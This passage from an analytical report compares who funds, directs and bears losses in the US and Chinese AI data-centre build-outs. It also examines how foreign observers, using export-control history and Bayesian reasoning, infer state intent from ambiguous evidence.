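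On present evidence, private investors would take most of the first losses if the American build-out failed, and companies still make most of the decisions. This is much closer to the first view than to the second. The public role is limited but growing, through federal land, a power plant that the government may own, a guaranteed place in the queue for permits, and possibly shares. At Piketon, Ohio, Japan's $33.3 billion would be less than 7 percent of the $500 billion total cost, but it pays for the electricity on which most of the campus depends. A small public share of the money can therefore bring a much larger share of the influence. An analyst in Beijing who looked only for US government spending on AI would find very little at Piketon, because Washington has contributed through tariffs, land and permits.

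## Who pays, who decides and who bears the loss in China

State money is easy to find in Chinese AI. Ministries announce investment totals in trillions of yuan, state-owned telecoms carriers build some of the largest sites, and cities advertise their subsidies. Analysts risk overcounting it, because an official total may include money that nobody has raised yet or that a private company would have spent anyway.

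### How the national computing network works

Most Chinese demand for compute comes from the east, where new data centres are expensive to build. The west has cheap land and power but few customers. Since 2022 the government has tried to match eastern demand with western land and power through East Data, West Computing, a programme that sends suitable work to western data centres. The national computing network extends the idea to the whole country.

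Xinhua describes the layout as "8+10+3". Eight regional hubs contain ten clusters of data centres, and planners develop computing and electricity supply together in three zones. Inner Mongolia is one of the hubs, and its cluster includes Huawei's site at Horinger. Renewable electricity there costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and data takes no more than 5 milliseconds to reach Beijing.

Hunan Provincial Government's *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026), an article from People's Daily Online, reports that operators choose a site for each computing job based on how urgent it is, what the customer will pay and which chips it needs. Remote surgery gets priority, while film rendering or training a large model can wait in a queue for machines farther away. Operators also have to know which machines are free. In mid-2026 a monitoring system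 at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen covered about 72 percent of China's AI computing capacity. By September the industry ministry was reporting coordinated monitoring nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

A national platform sells some of this capacity, with more than 2,000 products from over 200 suppliers. Suppliers apply to join, at least in Shanghai, where the city's data bureau (2026) invited companies to register if they connect their machines, report their capacity and provide a stable service, normally for a year or more. A national action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, describes the approach as market-led and government-promoted, and sets a 2028 target for linking most publicly offered compute. So far the platform is more like a broker than a state-owned provider, since most of the capacity it sells belongs to others.

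But a government that knows where most of the machines are and how busy they are could redirect them faster than one that would have to ask. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 also lets the state requisition civilian property in an emergency, which goes further than the American government's power to have military orders filled first.

The decisions start with the Politburo, which named the six infrastructure networks at a meeting on 28 April 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, is turning them into targets and projects. In August it set up a coordinating body that includes grid operators, telecoms carriers and compute suppliers, according to Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026).

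China's data centres have both state and private owners. China Mobile, which the state controls, has contracted for more than 7 GW of AI data centres, while the leading private computing companies in Inner Mongolia have invested over 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) there. The customers include both companies and local government. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that the 36 data centres in Langfang, an hour from Beijing, serve Huawei, the online retailer JD.com and others. A smaller centre in the mountains of Hubei serves tourism, local government and a company that processes satellite data.

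Officials present the six networks mainly as a way to raise domestic demand and steady economic growth, and the planned spending fits that description. Over five years the government expects more than 6 trillion yuan of investment in water networks, more than 5 trillion in the power grid and about 5 trillion in urban pipes, according to 人民日报 (2026). The government's latest figure for computing is 4 trillion. A planner who thought compute would decide the balance of world power would probably not put more money into water than into computing. Still, a government can want both growth and technological superiority, and data centres need the grid.

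### The $295 billion plan

The best-known figure for the network is smaller. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* cited unnamed sources who said officials were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of them, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including the AI chips.

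Government bonds and state investment funds would provide most of the money, and bank loans and private capital the rest, so the Chinese public would bear much of the loss if customers failed to appear. This would be a far more direct public commitment than the American government has made at Piketon. But the plan was still in early discussion, and the details could change.

The plan may not have been new either. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the figure to January 2025, when officials launching guidelines for data infrastructure projected total investment of around 2 trillion yuan over five years. That projection was a guess about spending by all investors, not a government decision to spend the money. Bloomberg's sources described something closer to a government budget, because their figure left out private companies. If Trivium China is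 right about the figure's origin, an American official could easily mistake a forecast of total investment for money the Chinese state has set aside to compete in AI.

The NDRC has since given a figure twice as large as Bloomberg's. According to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), it expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from enterprises. Chinese officials also use "enterprise" for state-owned companies, so the investors could be state-owned, like China Mobile, or private, like Alibaba. The larger figure probably includes private spending that Bloomberg's leaves out, but Xinhua gives no breakdown. In late August the NDRC was still working out how to finance the six networks, and on 2 September it held a meeting on lining up projects and matching them with bank loans (NDRC, 2026).

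China's $295 billion comes to $59 billion a year. The four largest American spenders expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, about twelve times as much. Trivium China makes a similar comparison and calls the Chinese sum "peanuts".

The comparison is misleading because it sets a Chinese public plan against spending by private American companies. The equivalent American figure would be federal spending on data centres, which is tiny, and by that measure China is far ahead. Bloomberg also notes that Chinese data centres generally cost less because labour, components and construction are cheaper and local governments offer incentives, so a dollar buys more building in China than in the United States. It may not buy more computing power, since chips cost more than the buildings that house them and Chinese buyers often have to settle for weaker chips.

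### What the private companies spend

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are the nearest Chinese equivalents of the American hyperscalers, and their spending has risen steeply. Alibaba's capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 60 percent in a year but down from 67.8 billion yuan the quarter before, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Tencent's was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion), more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (李, 2026). ByteDance is unlisted and publishes less. By September it was discussing spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double the year before, and perhaps $100 billion in 2027, according to reports collected in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026).

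ByteDance alone may therefore spend more this year than the state plan would in an average year. Adding Tencent's first nine months and Alibaba's two quarters brings the three companies to about $112 billion, nearly twice the state plan's annual rate, even without several months of Tencent's and Alibaba's spending. With the state plan's $59 billion included, China's total is almost a quarter of the American figure, compared with about a twelfth for the state plan alone. This estimate is rough because the $70 billion is an upper limit that ByteDance may not reach, some of the companies' spending is abroad, and nobody knows how much of the state plan's money will be spent in 2026.

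Tencent's sixfold rise in spending began from an unusually low base, which makes it look more like mobilisation than it may be. The company spent 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, below its own target. Its president, Martin Lau, blamed the supply of AI chips, which the company could not get for long periods, according to China Securities Journal (2026). This supports the earlier suspicion that Chinese companies could be ambitious despite spending little. The jump in 2026 is also weak evidence of a new instruction from Beijing, because a company that has waited a year for chips will buy a lot of them when it can.

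The companies give commercial reasons for building. 陈 (2026) reports in *阿里最新财报* that Alibaba attributes its spending to customer demand, more expensive components and the extra processors that AI agents need. Its cloud revenue grew 53 percent in a year, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said investment in AI compute should pay for itself within three years. Lau says Tencent is building mainly to launch new AI businesses, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026).

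The financing is also commercial. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares in August to pay for AI. ByteDance sought a $20 billion bank loan and raised the amount to $29.6 billion because demand from lenders was so strong. The interest rate was among the lowest any Chinese technology company has paid on such a loan. Two American banks, Citigroup and JPMorgan, coordinated the deal, helping to finance a company that many American officials regard as a tool of the Chinese state.

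Shareholders are already paying for the build-out. In the third quarter, free cash flow was about minus $10 billion at Tencent and minus $5 billion at Alibaba. ByteDance's first-half profit fell to $20 billion even though revenue grew by around 30 percent, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. If demand falls short, these companies' owners will bear the first losses, as Amazon's or Meta's would.

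In November Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term compute targets and its total investment because governments around the world were changing their rules on access to compute. A company building under state orders would be unlikely to tell investors that it might build less. But Wu was responding to a likely chip shortage, so his remarks are better evidence that Alibaba sets its own targets than that it wants less compute.

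### Provinces against each other

Local governments make it harder to attribute Chinese AI investment to a single national strategy. Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments that back AI companies of their own choosing, including some from other provinces. Anhui, an inland province west of Shanghai, justifies its investments in its AI development plan by citing regional competition, not national security or orders from Beijing. Chinese officials have long won promotion partly through local growth, and a data centre adds a large sum to local investment figures even if it employs few people.

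Wuhu, a city in Anhui, offered to cover up to 30 percent of what companies paid for AI chips, the Financial Times reported in 2025. A subsidy that large can decide which of two similar cities a company chooses, so some of the money only moves a data centre from one part of China to another. But Wuhu is also one of the ten national clusters. Beijing chose the location and the city is paying to attract companies to it, so local rivalry here serves the central plan.

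Other cities offer much less. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan (about $19 million) a year for computing and AI, according to 廉 (2026). This includes 50 million yuan of "compute vouchers", which companies can put towards the cost of renting capacity. The city has also set up a 3 billion yuan fund for information technology. Its annual budget is a small incentive compared with the more than 200 billion yuan of private investment in Inner Mongolia. In Jiangxi province, Jiujiang subsidises both compute and the electricity it uses, and has used more than half of a 2 billion yuan fund, mainly for power and computing, according to 张 and 徐 (2026).

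Local rivalry has also produced waste. In July 2025 Reuters reported that many of the newer data centres were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. A year later Guiyang Daily (2026) blamed regions for each building their own facilities, which left "islands" of compute with incompatible standards.

Yet Tencent's cloud chief, Dowson Tong, said in June 2026 that China did not have enough compute. A country can have idle data centres and customers who can't get the compute they need, because a few hundred older chips in a remote city can't train a leading model, and software written for one maker's chips may not run on another's. A foreign analyst who counts buildings will therefore overestimate what the country can do.

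The national network is partly an attempt to fix this. An executive at the company that runs a core node in Zhengzhou told Guiyang Daily that pooling had raised use across its network from less than 50 percent to full load. He has an interest in saying so, but the problem he describes is real. It makes the network look less like a grand design, because Beijing is connecting data centres it might have preferred local governments not to build.

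When a local project fails, the loss may fall on a local government financing company, which borrows to build infrastructure for a city. 付 (2026), an analyst at the rating agency Dagong, advises these companies to take part in computing cautiously, through supporting facilities and uses for the compute. They are better suited to building water pipes than to computing. In a companion paper, 付 warns that their finances will come under strain if they spend faster than projects bring in cash. A government determined to win regardless of losses would presumably not want its cities to hear this advice, though a rating agency doesn't speak for the government.

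### Where Beijing pulls companies in

DeepSeek's talks with the state-backed National AI Fund are the clearest case of a private AI developer moving towards the state. The company began as a hedge fund's side project and at first turned down outside money, partly to keep Beijing out of its plans abroad. It has since adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips.

Lin reports that DeepSeek preferred state-backed investors because they could offer access to compute as well as money, and attributes this to scarcity more than to political loyalty. If Lin is right, the Chinese government gained influence over DeepSeek in much the same way as Washington may have gained it over the tenant at Piketon, by controlling something the company could not easily get elsewhere. American export controls, which were meant to weaken Chinese AI, made compute scarcer in China and so may have pushed one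 of the country's most independent AI companies towards the state.

The Manus order of April 2026 was more coercive. Manus had Chinese founders but had moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta bought it, so other founders could see that moving abroad would not put them beyond Beijing's reach. The order shows that the Chinese government will decide who may own an AI company, which is different from deciding what the company builds. The United States has used similar powers. In 2019 American officials told the Chinese company Kunlun to sell Grindr, a dating app it already owned. Such an order therefore does not prove that a company serves a national drive for dominance.

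Pressure to buy Chinese chips is better evidence of central direction, because it changes which chips go into the data centres. Lin writes that Beijing is blocking companies from buying advanced American chips that they could legally acquire, and steering them towards Huawei. Bloomberg reported in June that shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China had not begun, although Washington had agreed to allow them, and took this as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence in domestic hardware. Nine types of Chinese AI chip had passed a government security review in May, making wider use in sensitive industries possible.

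This comes close to the test needed for the state-race view, which is whether a government makes companies accept worse chips while better foreign ones are legally on sale. The companies would not choose the worse chips for profit alone. Lin describes elaborate smuggling networks that bring restricted American chips into China, which suggests that buyers there don't consider domestic chips an adequate replacement.

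But commercial caution explains part of the shift. According to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026), ByteDance gave Chinese chips a larger share of its budget in May 2026 both to reduce its exposure to geopolitical risk and to heed Beijing's call. A company that could lose its American supplier at any moment has good reason to develop another. Alibaba also designs its own AI chips, so a policy that keeps Nvidia out could bring it customers.

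Turning away H200 chips is also a strange way to seek a decisive strategic advantage quickly. If China's leaders believed that the next two or three years would decide everything, they would let companies buy every H200 they could get and worry about self-reliance later. Instead, they are giving up computing power now to build a supply that the United States cannot cut off. One would expect this from a government preparing for a long rivalry, or from one that simply fears blackmail.

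### How far the centre directs it

The central government has the most influence over where data centres go, how they connect, whose chips they use and who may own the companies. It has less influence over how much the private companies spend. Even if Beijing dropped the $295 billion plan, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance would still spend nearly twice the plan's annual amount, so the plan could not replace their spending if they stopped building.

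Beijing's influence may extend beyond its direct orders, since Chinese companies have learned to anticipate what it wants. In 2020, ten days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators, the authorities halted the $37 billion stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Regulators later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. A Chinese executive who remembers this may buy Huawei chips without waiting to be told. American executives also try to please their government, but they can sue it and often win, so the lack of an order is stronger evidence of independence in the United States than in China.

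The official targets still do not appear to be driving how fast companies build. The industry ministry's plan for 2030 aims for 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, about four and a half times the level of June 2026, which would require growth of roughly 40 percent a year. Capacity grew by 177 percent in the year to June, and at that rate China would reach the target around the end of 2027, three years early. Planners may have set the target low because they expect chips to be scarce, but companies would still have to slow down considerably to build at the pace it requires.

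## What outsiders can observe, and how rivals have read it

Foreign governments rarely see the leases, guarantees and private arguments that show who controls a data centre. They mostly see construction, electricity use, trade in chips, and what companies and officials choose to publish. Much of this would look the same whether companies were building for their customers or a state was driving them to build.

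In April 1940 the British and Norwegian governments knew that German warships were moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' initial course seemed to confirm this. But the ships were on their way to invade Norway, and they would have taken the same course at first for either purpose. Jervis uses the case in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) to show how people often mistakenly treat a fact as proof of their theory because it fits, even when it fits a competing theory just as well. Only facts that one of the theories has trouble explaining can help to choose between them.

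### What each kind of evidence can show

Satellites can photograph a data centre throughout its construction. Analysts count the cooling units and transformers to estimate how much computing equipment the site can support, and compare images taken months apart to see how fast it is growing. They cannot tell from the images whether a hall serves shops and banks or an air force. Features that a commercial owner would not normally pay for, such as a blast-proof roof or an air-defence battery, would be more informative. But these became more ambiguous in March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the Gulf and gave ordinary companies a reason to want protection.

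Electricity use shows whether the machines are running, which matters in China, where many newer data centres have stood largely idle. An observer with detailed readings from the grid might also be able to tell training from everyday service. Demand from people using a chatbot or a shopping site rises and falls with the time of day. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, and its power draw can drop sharply when the chips pause together to exchange results or save their progress. But a foreign government rarely has such readings, batteries can smooth out the swings, and training a military model looks much like training a commercial one.

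Outsiders have almost no way to tell what an AI data center is computing. AI chips mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and the arithmetic is the same whether the numbers describe shopping habits or radar echoes. Operators usually encrypt the data going in and out. Even the building's owner may not know what is running, because cloud customers load their own software onto rented machines. A foreign inspector who walked through the halls would learn little without access to the machines or the customers' records, which companies guard from competitors as well as from foreign governments.

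Analysts can use chip purchases to estimate how much computing a country can do, but can infer little from them about its motives. Even those estimates are incomplete because customs records miss smuggled chips. Which chips companies buy can reveal more about motives than how many they buy. Beijing's pressure on companies to use slower domestic chips is hard to explain by profit alone, so an American analyst can learn more if Chinese companies don't buy Nvidia's H200 than if they place a very large order for it.

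Company accounts are harder to fake than press releases, because auditors check them and shareholders can sue over false ones. Anyone in Beijing can read that Amazon's free cash flow has turned negative. Accounts can also show whether customers are paying for the capacity. If a company kept building for years without customers and its lenders showed no concern, it would probably have a motive other than profit. An analyst would need to wait years before drawing that conclusion, though, since Amazon took nine years from its founding to report a full-year profit. The method also works better on American companies than on ByteDance, which is unlisted.

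Outsiders could learn more from customer contracts, but they usually see totals without names. Armies publish some of their purchases. Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters review of Chinese patents, tenders and research papers, which included a November 2024 tender for AI-powered robot dogs to scout for threats and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled it. A tender shows what an army wanted when it published the notice, but not what it received or whether the supplier's other business is connected to the army.

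The most direct link between a data centre and a defence ministry is a military reservation, which guarantees that the armed forces can use certain machines. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and some providers run separate facilities for classified work. These arrangements show that the American military uses commercial clouds, but they do not explain the build-out, because even the full $9 billion, spread over several years, equals only about 4 percent of what the four largest spenders invested in the third quarter of 2026. A rival cannot rule out secret reservations, which would be more worrying.

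Secrecy can be evidence of a state programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin that the work had probably become secret. His inference was sound because the physicists had no commercial reason to stop publishing. AI companies do have commercial reasons for secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety, and developers commonly use code names when they buy land for data centres. If several competing companies suddenly stopped discussing things they had recently boasted about to investors, that would be closer to what Flyorov saw.

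Omissions from official plans are also hard to interpret. Asia Times notes that China's plan for 2026 to 2030 does not explicitly mention military-civil fusion, although it keeps language consistent with the same aims. Beijing may be pursuing the policy less directly, or it may only have dropped a phrase that alarms Americans. As the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo explains, a state with hostile aims could take an action that requires no sacrifice as easily as a state with peaceful aims could.

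Outsiders therefore learn most from cases where profit and national ambition call for different decisions. A government might cover a company's losses so that the company can keep building, order it to build after its customers have left, or push paying customers aside in peacetime. Such events are rare and may come only after years of construction. New buildings are easy to see but show very little about why they were built. The analyst also needs unusually broad knowledge, and an agency that is good at counting transformers may have no one who can interpret a lease. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* describes an opaque information environment in which judging the competition takes expertise in fields from chip manufacturing to power generation.

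### How far the evidence should move an observer

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, is used to calculate how much a new observation should change a belief. The observer estimates how likely the observation would be if the belief were true and if it were false, then divides the first number by the second. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the ratio for the early course of the German ships was roughly 1.

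Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 25 percent chance that a rival's build-out is a state drive for dominance and a 75 percent chance that it is commercial. (These numbers are invented, and the example treats the two explanations as exclusive, though both could be true.) The odds of a state drive are 25 to 75, or 0.33. The rival's companies then double their spending. The analyst thinks this had an 88 percent chance under a state drive and an 80 percent chance under ordinary competition. Dividing 88 by 80 gives a ratio of 1.1, and multiplying the odds by it raises them to 0.37, a probability of 27 percent. Even news as dramatic as a doubling of spending should therefore raise this analyst's estimate by only two percentage points.

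Later, some of the companies get into trouble, and the government covers their losses so that they can keep building. The analyst gives this a 60 percent chance under a state drive and a 20 percent chance under the commercial explanation. The ratio of 3 raises the odds of a state drive to 1.1, which is a probability of 52 percent.

An analyst who would count a rescue as evidence of a state drive must also count a refusal as evidence against one. If the government had let the companies fail, the analyst would have put the chance of that outcome at 40 percent under a state drive and 80 percent under commercial investment. That ratio of one half would have lowered the probability of a state drive from 27 to 15 percent. David Sacks's statement in 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI deserves less weight than a real refusal, because no leading developer was failing when he made it.

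Another analyst could reasonably dispute these ratios. Governments sometimes rescue a large industry just to avoid a recession, and an analyst who expects that would find a rescue almost as likely under the commercial explanation. Others might think companies would never double their spending without official encouragement, or might start out more suspicious.

| Analyst | Ratios used | At the start | After spending doubles | After the rescue |
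|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.1, then 3 | 25% | 27% | 52% |
| Expects any government to rescue a large industry | 1.1, then 1.2 | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| Thinks doubled spending points to the state | 2, then 3 | 25% | 40% | 67% |
| Starts out suspicious | 1.1, then 3 | 60% | 62% | 83% |

Suppose a government would cut off chip sales once it thought a state drive more likely than not. It would cut them off if it followed the first analyst and wait if it followed the second. These two disagree only about why governments rescue companies, which satellite images can't settle. The suspicious analyst in the last row uses the same ratios as the first and makes no arithmetic error but ends up 31 points higher, and sharing intelligence would not close that gap.

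Analysts can also go wrong by counting the same news several times. Announcements of new data centres are seldom independent. If a single surge in demand lies behind ten of them, the last nine add very little evidence to the first. Treating all ten as independent, each with a ratio of 1.1, would raise the first analyst's estimate from 25 to 46 percent.

### Why Washington stopped trying to tell

Governments do not publish probabilities like these, but their policies give some idea of how suspicious they have become. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), Brian Kot, a master's student at Oxford, uses American export controls to trace the growth of suspicion towards China. He argues that distinguishability depends on which country has a technology as well as on the technology itself.

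Earlier work concentrated on the technology. Alan Hickey, a geopolitics analyst at OpenAI whose framework Kot builds on, considers what goes into an AI model, what it can do, what people use it for and where they deploy it. An enrichment plant needs uranium, which has few uses, but an AI model needs only data, algorithms and compute, which have many. This explains why AI is hard to classify, but not why Washington has worried much less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress.

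Kot attributes the difference to two features of a country's economy. The first, state-business relations, is how subordinate private companies are to the state, which determines how easily a government could press them to divert their technology to the army. The second, civil-military integration, is how interwoven civilian and military industry are, which determines how likely a civilian advance is to reach the army without any pressure. When subordination and integration are both high, a foreign government has more reason to treat a civilian capability as a military one.

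Outsiders can look for signs of state ties in both companies and countries. For a company, Kot lists the share of revenue from defence customers, executives with military or government backgrounds, party organisations, golden shares and reliance on subsidies. For a country, the signs include a national fusion strategy and laws that oblige companies to support the state's objectives. A Chinese analyst would also find several of these signs in the United States, including military contracts and federal shareholdings. Kot cites scholars who think that public and private institutions are even more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in China's.

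Kot hypothesizes that American export controls should become stricter as Washington sees more civil-military integration in China, and as it sees Chinese business as more subordinate to the state. He tests this against the history of the controls. After the Chinese army crushed the protests of 1989, the United States banned arms sales to China, but American companies still wanted to sell computers there. Officials decided to treat civilian and military customers differently. From 1996, companies could sell computers capable of up to 7 billion theoretical operations per second to Chinese civilian customers without a licence, while the limit for military customers was 2 billion. Market reforms in China made the distinction more credible, because state firms were becoming corporations and private firms were multiplying. In 2020, the United States still exported about $22.6 billion of controlled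 dual-use technology to China, 97.9 percent of it without a licence.

Military-civil fusion and the Party's tighter grip on business gradually undermined this confidence. The change is visible in the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with certain technology. Kot scraped the listings and used a language model to classify the official reasons for them. In May 2019, just before Washington added Huawei, the list had 132 Chinese entries for supporting military use in China. By March 2025 it had 712. The 580 new entries made up 66 percent of all Chinese additions in that period, far more than those for human rights abuses or for diverting goods to Russia. In April 2025 China had 1,065 entries of all kinds, second only to Russia, which was at war in Ukraine and had 1,083. The United Arab Emirates was third with 185.

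Listing companies one by one had a weakness, since a listed company's business could continue under a new name until officials caught up. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to all of China. The rules covered ordinary commercial products that nobody had modified for military use. For these goods, the American government had largely stopped trying to distinguish between types of Chinese customers.

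This history fits Kot's hypotheses, but Kot acknowledges that a single case cannot support a general theory. The thesis covers only the American view of China and does not examine whether Beijing judges American companies in the same way. Hostility toward China could also cause both strict controls and the belief that Chinese companies are arms of the state. During the Korean War, for example, the United States put a total embargo on China regardless of which customers were civilian. To separate the effect of hostility from that of distinguishability, Kot suggests comparing two periods of equal hostility but different distinguishability, and concedes that no such pair may exist.

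The Entity List also records American accusations, which can have other motives. Kot notes that Washington listed Huawei partly to put pressure on China in trade talks. Xiao explains the chip controls differently in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), a Columbia University dissertation. Xiao argues that states often impose sanctions when they are about to lose their leverage, and that the United States acted as China was approaching independence in semiconductors. On this account, Washington might have restricted chips even if it could have identified every military customer. Both explanations may be partly right, but their relative importance matters because a clearer separation between Chinese companies and the army would help with the problem Kot describes but do little about the one Xiao describes.

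### The Pentagon's list

When Kot finished the thesis in May 2025, neither Baidu nor Alibaba's cloud division was on any of the three American blacklists it compared. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies, which has 188 entries by Asia Times's count. A listing bars a company from American defence contracts and research funding and serves as a warning to investors, but has no immediate legal effect on ordinary trade. Alibaba said it operated independently of China's military, and the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of using national security as an excuse to discriminate against foreign businesses.

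Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence against Alibaba. According to Asia Times, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 on a declassified White House memo which alleged that the company gave the PLA customer data, AI services and information about unpatched software flaws. Alibaba rejected the allegations as a malicious attempt to damage trade relations. The allegations are serious. If true, they would mean that Alibaba has a working relationship with the army, but they would not show that the army or the Party decides how many data centres it builds. The Pentagon had released a version of the list in February and withdrawn it over concerns about diplomatic timing, so the date of a listing depends partly on diplomacy.

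Cheng and Lim found no state equity in Baidu or Alibaba Cloud, so private ownership evidently did little to reassure the Pentagon. American AI companies were less worried. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). The sales were legal because the controls apply to particular entities and places, and Singapore is not a restricted place. Some of the sales may predate the June listing. Even so, companies that saw themselves as part of a national effort to defeat China would be unlikely to sell AI to its largest technology firms.

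A Chinese official could draw up a similar list of American military companies. According to a US Congressional Research Service report cited by Asia Times, Claude had become the Pentagon's most widely deployed frontier model and American forces used it in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. But in March the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned federal agencies from using Claude, because the company refused to remove safeguards against uses such as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The military reportedly continued to use Claude in its strikes on Iran.

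An analyst in Beijing would have to weigh evidence for both readings. The refusal is much more likely to come from an independent company than from an instrument of the state. The punishment is more likely to come from a government that expects companies to obey, and the continued use suggests that a refusal may make little difference during a war.

### AlphaGo and Stargate in Chinese eyes

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind had built to play the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind was a London laboratory with an American owner. Xiao studied how the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), reacted in more than 11,000 of its publications, using the synthetic control method. This method combines unaffected series into a comparison that closely matched the affected series before an event, then estimates the event's effect from the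 gap that opens between them afterward. Xiao found that AlphaGo led to a significant increase in the PLA's publications on military AI, and calls it a "Sputnik moment" for China.

Xiao also analysed the researchers' writing and concluded that they used DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American power in AI. In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao writes that they "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". Not only junior researchers were interested. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) described high-level military seminars on the match and reported that PLA strategists saw it as proof that AI could help commanders make decisions in war.

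Google's withdrawal from Maven two years later showed that the researchers were only partly right about state power. The publications are also better evidence of what military researchers thought worth writing than of what China's leaders believed. A researcher who wants a larger budget has good reason to describe a foreign board-game program as a sign of American military power.

Chinese commentary on Stargate shows that such mistakes can happen without secrecy. 李 and 杨 treated Stargate as a government programme. They apparently confused it with a proposal to Congress, although both the proposal and the Stargate announcement were public. Stargate's launch at the White House must have made the error easier to make.

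### Whether rivals see too much central direction

These mistakes fit Jervis's 1968 observation that governments tend to see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". Officials know how much bargaining and confusion lies behind their own policies, but they see only the results of another government's, so they look for a single plan to explain them. In the late 1880s, German and American agents in Samoa provoked each other while their governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands. Each government tended to assume that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Jervis saw the same tendency in the US House of Representatives, where Democrats and Republicans each tended to think the other party was more disciplined and united.

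American claims about China in 2026 offer a test of the idea. Opposition to new data centres grew rapidly in the United States that year, and some politicians and investors said China was behind it. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed some of the opposition on "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers of protests against it were proxies for the Chinese government. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that O'Leary later admitted he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit.

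Some Chinese activity was real. In June, OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it believed were operating from China. One group, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills (The News International, *Openai bans China-linked accounts over fake electricity bill outrage*, 2026). In August, the social network X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which were posting about American AI and energy policy in a way that X considered manipulative (Walker, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, 2026).

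The case for a larger Chinese role relies mostly on motive and funding. In *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, a commentary published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Owen (2026) argues that Beijing wants to slow American AI so that China can catch up. Owen points to Neville Roy Singham, a Shanghai-based billionaire who funds left-wing groups that criticise data centres. Even Owen expects Chinese propaganda only to make the American build-out more expensive, not to stop it.

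There is very little evidence that any of this caused the opposition. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that Walker cites, 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in August 2026, up 12 points since the spring. OpenAI reported that the campaigns it uncovered had failed to catch on, so they can hardly explain so large a rise. Industry groups that blame China admitted to Axios, in *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, that they could not say exactly how many hostile posts came from China or its proxies. Alethea, a company whose research on foreign influence received wide press coverage, told Richards that it did not try to measure impact. Richards found that nearly all the foreign material in that research was translated, reposted or repackaged work by American journalists and researchers. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*,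 Capelouto (2026) quotes Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy, who thinks Chinese state media is probably "riding that wave" and did not start it.

According to Brumfiel, OpenAI thought the operator of the accounts was probably a private Chinese technology company working for "provincial-level government clients". Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviews the wider evidence and finds that the groups behind the fake accounts are tiny and behave in ways that make direction by the Party unlikely. Even the genuine Chinese activity therefore looks more like contract work for a province than a national campaign. Americans who attribute it to Beijing see more central direction than the evidence supports, as Jervis would expect.

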